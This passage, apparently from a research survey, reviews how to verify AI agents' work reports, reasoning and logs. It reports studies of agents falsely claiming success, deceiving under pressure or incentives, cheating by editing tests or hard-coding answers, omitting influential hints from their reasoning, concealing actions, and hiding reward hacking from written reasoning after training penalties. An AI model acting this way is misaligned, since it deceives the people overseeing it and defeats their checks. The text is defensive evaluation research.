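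In AppWorld, a second benchmark, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, so labelling their claims doesn't require interpreting a message. In 75.8% of the failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". This figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail", because the other two write "success" every time they finish. The models in this part of the study, including GPT-4o, were also old.

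Many evaluations combine task performance and honest reporting into one score. One rubric in *AgentSWE* gives 10 of its 100 points for honest reporting. An agent built by GPT-5.6 Sol achieved none of five required outcomes and said it was blocked. It scored 4 points, 2 of them for honesty. A developer comparing total scores would hardly notice that this agent had told the truth.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring the task and the report separately. To test an evaluation, they would keep the execution record fixed and attach three different reports to it: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. The task score should be the same for all three, and the reporting score should favour the accurate one. The hedged report is included because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming nothing. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip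 in seven places, but one of the buttons didn't have it. The best correction keeps the claim for the places the agent did update and points out the missing button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but it would lose useful information.

Keeping the scores separate matters even more in training. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a project that trained a model to predict tool outputs. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. If a judge's score depends on claims that haven't been checked, training can improve the report without improving the work.

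### Mistakes and deception

The labels so far don't depend on why the agent made a false claim. A developer can decide whether to merge some code without knowing the reason, but someone trying to fix the agent needs it. Better tests may prevent an honest mistake, but they won't stop an agent that misreports the results.

Agents can easily make honest mistakes because they are poor at checking their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands. The researchers found the point in each run at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, and ran the official test on it. They then compared the result with the results of the agent's own checks.

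The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of these runs. When a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but the checks exposed errors in only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agent's checks were correct. An agent could therefore sincerely report "I tested it and it works" about such a solution and be wrong almost half the time, whereas "I ran these three checks and found no errors" would be faithful as long as the agent had run them.

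A false claim is more likely to be deception if the agent had the correct information in front of it. Ordinary logs are often not enough to tell. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of the problem in 48.17% of the self-reporting episodes.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, built a benchmark to separate deception from incompetence. They define deception as an agent misrepresenting the actual situation in pursuit of its objectives. Each task gives the agent the relevant facts. For example, a tool returns an explicit message that a file doesn't exist, and the benchmark checks whether the agent still reports downloading it.

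Every task comes in two versions with the same facts, tools and requirements. The neutral version contains routine instructions. The other adds one of four inducements:

- *pressure*, such as a warning that missing a deadline may lead to the agent's replacement;
- an *incentive*, such as a better ranking;
- an *opportunity*, such as a system that trusts the agent's own review status;
- a *conflict*, such as an instruction to preserve an earlier conclusion that the evidence no longer supports.

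The 1,532 pairs span 28 professional fields and cover reports on tool use, coding tasks, and long tasks in which new facts arrive midway. The deception rates for five of the nine models were as follows, with the neutral version first.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
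| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |

The rate rose for all nine models on all three kinds of task, by an average of 55.73 percentage points on the long tasks. Good behaviour in the neutral version did not reliably predict good behaviour under an inducement. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 had one of the lowest rates in the neutral version and the highest rate when the inducement was present.

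The increases are better evidence of deception than the rates. A model that tends to overlook error messages should overlook them about equally often in both versions, so carelessness alone can't easily explain a jump from 3% to nearly 100%. A high rate in the neutral version is more ambiguous, since a model may lose track of the facts during a long task.

Even the increases don't prove an intention to deceive. A model instructed to preserve an earlier conclusion may interpret this as part of its job, and write the false statement because someone with authority seems to have asked for it. The verdicts also came from another language model, Claude Fable 5, although it agreed with the combined judgement of human annotators on 97% of 100 sampled cases. Because the researchers designed the inducements to produce deception, the rates don't show how often a company's agents deceive people in ordinary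 work.

An evaluator should first use the record to label the claim in a work report, and then consider whether the agent was being deceptive. For example, anyone can verify that the agent reported a download after the tool returned an error. Concluding that the agent lied requires further evidence, such as a comparison of the same task with and without a motive to lie.

### Declaring the purpose of each action

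An agent writes its work report after the work is done, when it can choose a description that fits the result. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, instead make the agent explain each action before taking it. They change the *harness*, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls, so that it runs a command only after the model has declared what type of action it is and given a reason of at least 20 characters.

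The agent can declare seven types of action. Three are read-only: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are setting something up, making a lasting change, undoing an earlier change and cleaning up temporary files. The harness compares the files in the agent's workspace before and after each command. If the agent declared a read-only action and a file changed, the declaration was false.

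This is a small refinement mapping, fixed before the run starts, in which "read-only" means "no file in the workspace changed". The harness writes the declarations and effects to a journal outside the workspace, where the agent can't alter them. It also cuts off network access so a command can't have lasting effects elsewhere.

Suppose an agent has to make a set of failing tests pass, and it runs a command that comments out one line of the test file. The command alone doesn't show whether the agent is experimenting or disabling a test it can't satisfy. If the agent declared "testing a hypothesis", the harness records a contradiction because the file changed. The harness also flags any change to a file the operator has marked as protected, such as a test, whatever the agent declared.

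Bobadilla and colleagues tried the system on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass the tests only by cheating, by changing them or by writing code that gives the wrong answers they require. An honest agent should report that the tests are faulty. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, cheated in 49 of their 400 completed runs.

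The journal exposed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs (90%). In all 44, the agent had disclosed it in a stated reason, such as "Replace the incorrect formula with a hardcoded lookup table of expected values". The automatic comparison of types and effects contradicted the agent in only three runs, all among these 44, so it caught no cheating that a person reading the reasons would have missed.

One cause is that the agents mostly edited code with special file-editing tools. The harness labels these edits as lasting changes, so the agents make no declaration about them that could be wrong. The agents hardly ever used the command line to change things, and declared 96.3% of their commands read-only.

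The 90% figure also isn't a detection rate in the usual sense, because the researchers first used the benchmark's rules to identify the cheating runs, and two people then read the reasons given for the actions that carried out the cheat. The researchers didn't measure how often the reasons in honest runs would look suspicious. They also didn't compare the journal with an ordinary log, where a reviewer might also have spotted a table of hard-coded answers.

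The method worked here because the agents were candid. In the other five runs, the reasons the agents gave were vague or incomplete. One agent edited a test and gave the reason "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." The test was incorrect, because the benchmark's designers had made it so, but the agent didn't mention that it was changing the test in order to pass. Comparing files can't show whether a stated reason is the real one.

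Bobadilla and colleagues note that the harness could require a declared type for file edits too. It could then catch an agent that edits a test file and declares the edit an experiment. It still wouldn't catch an agent that declares a lasting change and writes a lookup table, because that declaration is true. To catch the lookup table, the mapping would need a more demanding term than "changed a file", such as "implements the specification", and someone would have to supply a test for that term that the agent hadn't seen.

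## Checking when the record is shortened, hidden or unreliable

The checks described so far assume that the evaluator has the whole execution record and can trust it. Steps are often missing, and sometimes the record is wrong. FaithDetector, for example, can't detect a step that is missing from both the report and the record.

### How steps disappear

A system may group several tool calls into one action, such as "run the release script", and display only that. An agent may delegate part of a job to a second agent and get back a result without the steps behind it. Because a language model can only read so much text at once, long runs also go through *compaction*, in which a model replaces the earlier history with a summary. The agent then works from the summary as if it were the history. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long runs.

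An agent's own report can leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's report referred to about one action in eleven. A reader could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log from the report alone.

All of these are abstractions, but usually nobody has written a mapping for them or proved anything about them. Even a full log can fit several accounts unless the mapping rules this out, and a log with gaps can fit many more.

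### The same runs with steps hidden

In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested whether language models that judge agents' runs still reach the right verdict when some steps are hidden. They call this property *Verification Transport*. They used 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, in which the judge must decide whether a particular step was correct (AgentProcessBench), whether a run was safe (ATBench), which of two runs was better (PlanRewardBench), or whether an agent did what the user asked without obeying instructions planted in the material it read (AgentDojo).

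The *native* version of each case was the benchmark's original record. In the *abstracted* versions, a marker replaced a block of steps to imitate grouping, delegation or compaction. The *restored* versions put the hidden steps back. The researchers didn't rerun any agent, so the correct verdict was the same for every version of a case.

Seven models served as judges, most of them open-weight and none among the strongest now available. Each model judged the cases in four ways:

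- *Direct*: it reads the record and gives a verdict.
- *Evidence-first*: it decides whether the visible evidence is sufficient, and abstains if not.
- *Step-requesting*: it may ask for one hidden block before deciding, but may not abstain.
- *Two-stage*: it reviews its evidence-first verdict against the same evidence, and may abstain.

The main measure covers only verdicts that were correct on the native version:

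$$\text{loss rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that became wrong} + \text{verdicts that went missing}}{\text{verdicts that were correct on the native version}}.$$

The judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts under grouping, 30.9% under delegation and 20.3% under compaction. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but the judges then lost 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct.

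Suppose a judge starts with 100 correct verdicts, and we then group some of the steps in the record. About 69 verdicts stay correct, 13 become wrong, and 18 are missing because the judge abstains or gives no usable answer. When we restore the steps, about 27 of the 31 lost verdicts become correct again (the recovery rate for grouping alone is 87.9%), but about 4 of the 69 that had stayed correct no longer are. The judge ends up with 92 or 93 correct verdicts, although the restored record contains every original step. The remaining losses presumably come from the restored record's different layout or from the judge's inconsistency.

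The judges' inconsistency also explains some of the recovery. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts just by asking the judges again while the steps were still hidden. Restoring only the tool and action names recovered 34–54%, and restoring everything recovered 74–83%. A log meant for later checking should therefore include each call's inputs and outputs as well as its name.

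### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

The four ways of judging failed differently. This table shows what happened under grouping to every 100 initially correct verdicts. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Way of judging | Still correct | Wrong | No verdict | Correct among verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 83.6 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 84% |
| Evidence-first | 65.5 | 10.6 | 24.0 | 86% |
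| Step-requesting | 75.0 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 81% |
| Two-stage | 50.7 | 9.4 | 39.9 | 84% |

A judge can have a low loss rate even if it guesses when it needs more evidence. Direct judging has the lowest loss rate and two-stage judging the highest, but nearly all the direct judge's losses are wrong verdicts, which look just like right ones. When a judge abstains, someone at least knows to check the hidden steps.

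The two-stage judge makes fewer errors mainly because it abstains more often. When it does give a verdict, it is right about as often as the direct judge. This comparison is rough because each way of judging starts from a different set of correct verdicts.

It is odd to count every abstention on AgentDojo as a failure, because nobody can rule out an unauthorised action in steps they can't see. Under grouping, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.4% of its correct AgentDojo verdicts when judging directly and 95.1% when judging in two stages. Across all the benchmarks, 91.4% of its two-stage losses were missing verdicts. Its direct verdicts were mostly right, but many must have gone beyond the evidence.

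The errors also tend to favour the agent. When steps were hidden on ATBench and AgentDojo, the direct judge approved 41.3% of the runs it had correctly rejected, but rejected only 6.6% of those it had correctly approved. This is probably because the hidden steps often included the one that made the run unacceptable.

Neither letting a judge request hidden steps nor adding a second review solved the problem. The judge requested the steps in only 37.4% of cases. The second review corrected 8.7% of the wrong first verdicts but made 28.5% of the correct ones wrong.

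Many verdicts were also unreliable when nothing was hidden. Gemini 3.7 Flash, judging ATBench runs directly from the full record, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe runs) of 56.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the correct verdicts that judges no longer reached once information was hidden were therefore probably lucky guesses.

### When a summary replaces the steps

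Sheshanarayana and Goli replaced the hidden steps with bare markers, whereas real compaction leaves a summary that could help or mislead a judge. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) measured how well agents themselves cope with such summaries, using tasks that had been solved in all three trial runs without compaction. Twelve models each summarised the history partway through, and the same agent then continued from each summary. Accuracy fell to 56.7% on average, and to 68.5% with the best summariser. Some summaries left out facts, so the agent repeated work until it ran out of permitted actions. Others presented tentative evidence as conclusions, so the agent stopped too early. An evaluator who relied on such a summary could draw the same false conclusion.

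A summary therefore also needs checking. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that much of the reasoning in compaction summaries had no source in the outputs the agent had received. Its remedy is to check each entry, much as one would check the claims in a work report, and delete the unsupported entries.

If the summary left out a fact, the evaluator needs the original steps to recover it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing a pointer to the full transcript at each compaction, along with a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it. For each delegation, it recommends recording the task, the permissions passed on and the result. At 512 bytes per entry, a thousand such entries take up about half a megabyte, not counting the transcripts.

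### Pass or fail

Many benchmarks reduce a whole run to "pass" or "fail". In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass doesn't show that the agent has the ability being tested, that it will be useful in practice, or that it acted safely. For example, agents have passed by finding the answers online or by changing the scoring code. Agents have also failed because a tool was missing or the grader was too strict.

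Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, an earlier benchmark related to the customer-service tasks that Advani studied. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, used language models to search the logs for faults in the tasks themselves, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors.

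The main score was the probability that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. Averaged over 13 models, it rose from 20.8% to 40.0% once the researchers removed the faulty tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails will always raise the average, so the evidence for hidden ability comes from the manual checks, not the increase.

On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although their overall scores were similar.

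Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent might find. They respond to the objection that only results matter in the real world by arguing that a benchmark is supposed to predict future behaviour, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not be repeated.

The most serious objection is that reading logs at scale requires language-model judges, which also make mistakes. In the case study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that people had identified, so about a third of its flags were wrong by that standard. This is accurate enough for choosing what people should read, but not for deciding what to delete from a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend first confirming that the logs contain everything needed to answer the question, then testing judges against human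 labels.

### Who wrote the record

A complete-looking record can still be false, so it matters who wrote it.

| Written by | Examples | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| the agent | closing report, checklist, progress notes | what the agent stated |
| the harness | log of tool calls and outputs | what happened, if the harness logged it correctly |
| the system that carried out the action | a bank's payment record, the commit on a server | the effect itself, if the agent can't alter the record |

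Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, retells a developer's story about an agent that resumed an interrupted job. The agent found a nearly finished task list and a project folder with no unsaved edits, but the earlier attempt had changed nothing. It ticked off the remaining items and declared the job done, again without changing anything. The list and the folder were both left by the same failed attempt, so their apparent agreement was not independent evidence that the work had been done. Comparing the project's first and last commits would have immediately shown that nothing had changed.

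For this reason, Jarmak wants every claim of completion to be checked against an observation from the system that owns the state. For example, "I changed the cloud settings" should be checked by reading the settings from the cloud provider. Evidence isn't independent just because of where it is stored. In AppWorld, for instance, the agent itself writes the word "success" to the database.

The harness's log is better evidence than the agent's notes, but it too comes from a single source. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness refused them and logged neither the message nor the refusal. This gap or a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests.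 Every entry in those logs was true, and nothing indicated that anything was missing.

A hash only shows that nobody has changed the log since it was written, not that the log was accurate to begin with. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its log in 28 runs, and the hashes passed verification every time. The journal that Bobadilla and colleagues kept out of the agent's reach also depends on the harness to record events accurately.

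Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 logs and gave the altered and original versions to different readers. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals as altered. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The models also overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

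Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues ran a separate program that recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms about invented or rewritten entries on 84 unaltered logs.

The record of processes was important when the harness also falsified what the model saw. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass, so even an honest agent would have reported a pass. The operating system's exit code for the test revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the test failed. The method works only if whoever runs the second recorder is honest, and it can't check the text of a run's final tool output, which never goes back to the model. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so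 nobody knows how well the method works on much longer runs.

### Agents that misdescribe their earlier activity

Agents have given misleading accounts of their own earlier actions outside tests designed to provoke this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. In five, its steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs.

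That is reassuring about the listed cases, but an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display its activity as carefully as any other security-critical software.

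## Checking the reasons an agent gives for its actions

Even a complete and accurate record shows only what an agent did, not why. Suppose an office agent compares two suppliers, orders paper from supplier B and reports, "I chose B because it was cheaper." The record can confirm that the agent saw both prices, that B's was lower and that the order went to B. But the agent might have picked B because it came first in the list.

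An agent that says it chose B "because it was cheaper" implies that it would probably have chosen differently if B had cost more. To test this, an evaluator can restore the situation just before the choice, raise B's price and let the agent choose again. Pres and colleagues define faithful reasoning in much this way. They change the factor that the agent described as decisive in its reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

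An agent's choices can vary from run to run, so the evaluator needs several runs of each version. If the agent picks B in 19 of 20 runs at the original price and in 2 of 20 at the higher price, the price clearly matters. If it still picks B in 18 of 20 runs at the higher price, the stated reason is doubtful but not refuted, because B might also deliver faster, and either advantage might be enough on its own.

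Most published tests replace the office with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which researchers can run thousands of times.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the researcher supplies a possible reason for the answer and then looks for it in the model's explanation:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers A.
2. Ask again, but add that a professor thinks the answer is C, which is wrong.
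3. If the model now answers C, the hint presumably changed its answer.
4. Read the stated reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

If the reasoning presents C as the result of a calculation and never mentions the professor, it leaves out the factor that changed the answer. A mention of the professor is less informative, since it shows only that the model disclosed this one influence.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write out step-by-step thinking before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so a lack of space can't explain the omissions. In another experiment, models rewarded only for results learned to exploit hints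 but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old, and later results vary much more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, information about the grader and an answer obtained without permission. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In these cases, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

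These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the professor hint, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, hardly better than chance. So a gap of a few points between two models means little, as does a comparison between studies that used different classifiers.

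The type of hint can also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, tests that use only misleading hints will overestimate how often models disclose what influenced them.

### What the answer leaves out

A reasoning model produces step-by-step thinking and an answer that the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched each separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

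| Where hint-related words appear | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate of acknowledgement in the other study, mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93.0% of its thinking but in none of its 819 answers. At the other extreme, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its thinking alone in only 19.6% of cases. Someone who reads only an agent's closing message could therefore judge its honesty very differently from someone who also reads its thinking.

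An answer that only names an option gives no reasons, so leaving out the hint makes it incomplete but not false. The omission is more serious if the answer gives some other justification, and a keyword search can't distinguish the two cases.

The keyword search also misses paraphrases, and some of its keywords, including "source", "pattern" and "consistent", occur in ordinary reasoning. A model can also mention the professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion determined its answer. This may be why the professor hint had the highest rate of acknowledgement in the keyword search but one of the lowest when a language model judged the reasoning. Finally, the study counted every case in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. Some models would have chosen that option without the hint, so leaving the hint out of their reasoning would be accurate.

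### Predicting the model from its explanation

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models ignore hints more often and then have nothing to disclose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem" and proposes testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs.

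For example, suppose a model judges that a 45-year-old patient doesn't have heart disease, and explains that the patient is fairly young and has normal blood pressure. The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose a similar patient, such as one who is 65 but otherwise the same.
2. Show an observer the original case, the model's answer and the new case, but not the explanation. The observer predicts the model's answer for the new patient.
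3. Show the observer the explanation as well, and ask for another prediction.
4. Ask the model about the new patient and score both predictions.

If age really influenced the first answer, the explanation should make the observer more likely to expect a different answer for the older patient. Over many cases, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

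where the two accuracies are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they provide 6 of the 20 points still available, so the NSG is 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% means that the explanations make prediction perfect, and a negative score means that they mislead the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For most datasets, they described real records in words and paired those that differed in at most two features. Five smaller language models were the observers.

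Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5–15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, which fits a preference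 for saving women better than the stated principle.

Unlike that example, the overall pattern mostly doesn't suggest a hidden bias. In the income questions, misleading explanations became more common when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

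As with the sorting algorithms, good predictions don't show which process the network uses, but they are enough for many practical purposes. A manager who reads that the agent prefers cheaper suppliers mostly wants to know what it will buy when prices change.

### Explanations written by another model

An explanation might help the observer simply because it argues sensibly for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family, which had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's computation.

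| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Rounding accounts for the small discrepancies in the last column.)

The models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every model family, even when the substitutes came from a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from the models reading their own earlier thinking, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't produce separate thinking.

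The differences are consistent but small. An outside model that had seen only the question and the answer could supply about nine-tenths of the predictive value. A high NSG is therefore mostly evidence that the explanation gives good general reasons for the answer, and only the remaining tenth or so bears on self-knowledge. Even that tenth could arise without the model inspecting its own computation, because the same training shapes both how a model decides and how it explains its decisions. Its explanations may therefore fit its behaviour better than another model's would.

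### From reasoning to conclusion to action

An agent's action can fail to match its reasoning because the agent draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning, or because it draws a conclusion and then does something else. Wang (2026) separated these two causes in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, using language models that play Texas Hold'em poker.

Poker suits the purpose because a simple rule connects a few numbers to a decision. *Equity* is the share of the pot a hand should win on average, and *pot odds* are the share of the final pot that the player must pay to stay in. In the main diagnostic test, the agent had to write down its estimate of both numbers, the rule, and a decision marked with a tag. It then sent its action to the game. One hand went like this:

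| Part of the response | Content |
|---|---|
| Estimates | equity 0.42, pot odds 0.167 |
| Rule | fold if equity is below pot odds; raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05; otherwise call |
| What the rule implies | raise, because 0.42 is greater than 0.217 |
| Stated decision | call |

The agent explained that the hand was too "marginal" to justify raising. If it then sends "call" to the game, its action matches its stated decision, but the decision doesn't follow from the rule it just wrote. Calling may even have been the better play, since the rule is crude. The remark about marginal strength may also be closer to the real reason than the rule is, in which case the agent's account would include the real reason along with a rule that didn't determine its decision.

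Wang found that agents nearly always carried out the decisions they stated, but only if the evaluator identified those decisions correctly.

| Model | Mismatch, decision read from a tag | Mismatch, decision read from free text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | not measurable |

The free-text method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the conclusion. If an agent wrote, "I should raise. Against a stronger player it would be best to call", and then raised, the method would record "call" as the conclusion and report a mismatch. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. Most of the apparent unfaithfulness therefore came from errors in reading the text.

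The low figures are also limited because the tag comes just before the action in the same response, so the model has little opportunity to change its plan. An agent that announces a plan and carries it out forty tool calls later might do worse. DeepSeek-Reasoner's figure covers only the 62% of responses that contained a tag.

The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. For 1,928 of Haiku's decisions, Wang calculated a reference action by applying the rule to simulated odds. Haiku's action differed from the reference in 731 cases, of which 653 contained enough information to classify. Haiku had badly misjudged its equity in 37.8% of those 653 cases and misapplied its own rule in 33.4%. The other 28.8% were borderline. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, as misapplied rules made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

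In 99.5% of the cases where Haiku misapplied its rule, the rule implied a raise and the agent did something more cautious. Poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualitative caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. An evaluator who finds that an agent departs from its stated rule should therefore check whether the departures are mostly in one direction, which would suggest an unstated preference.

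Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, describe a system that checks an agent's reasoning before it acts. The system examines whether the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence support each step, and repairs the steps that fail. In their example, an agent correctly answers "Animorphs" to a quiz question, but only because a phrase reminds it of a book in that series, so it assumes the answer it is trying to work out. Yuan and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful, but they are measuring whether it is justified. If the loose association did lead the agent to its answer, the agent's account is faithful even though the reasoning is bad.

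### Reports of the agent's own state

Agents also explain their behaviour by describing their own state, as in "I stopped because I was confident in the result". Such an explanation should change when the agent's situation changes, but not when only the surrounding wording changes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

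The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new demand. With each tool call, they also had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In half of the 80 main runs, they could use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning them to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other runs, they instead had a tool for checking the system's status.

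After a model used the reset tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one pair of reports, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic", although the task was still impossible. The status tool produced smaller drops than the reset tool in all four models, with no drop in Claude Opus 4.5.

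Further runs showed that the tool's description was mainly responsible. The ratings fell just as much when Szeider kept the description and made the tool's reply neutral. In another version, Szeider instructed the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions succeeded and to treat language about strain as cosmetic, but the effect persisted in two of the four models.

Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were unfaithful. The description may have changed something inside the model, and the rating may have reflected that change accurately. The rating would then be faithful to the model's state but useless as evidence about the task. The experiment also tested ratings that the models had to give, not their reasons for choosing an action. Still, if an agent becomes more optimistic partway through a job, the evaluator should look for a result that justifies the change before treating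 it as a sign of progress.

### When training penalises the written reasoning

Because written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, developers might want to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The shortcuts were cases of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

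According to the main results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

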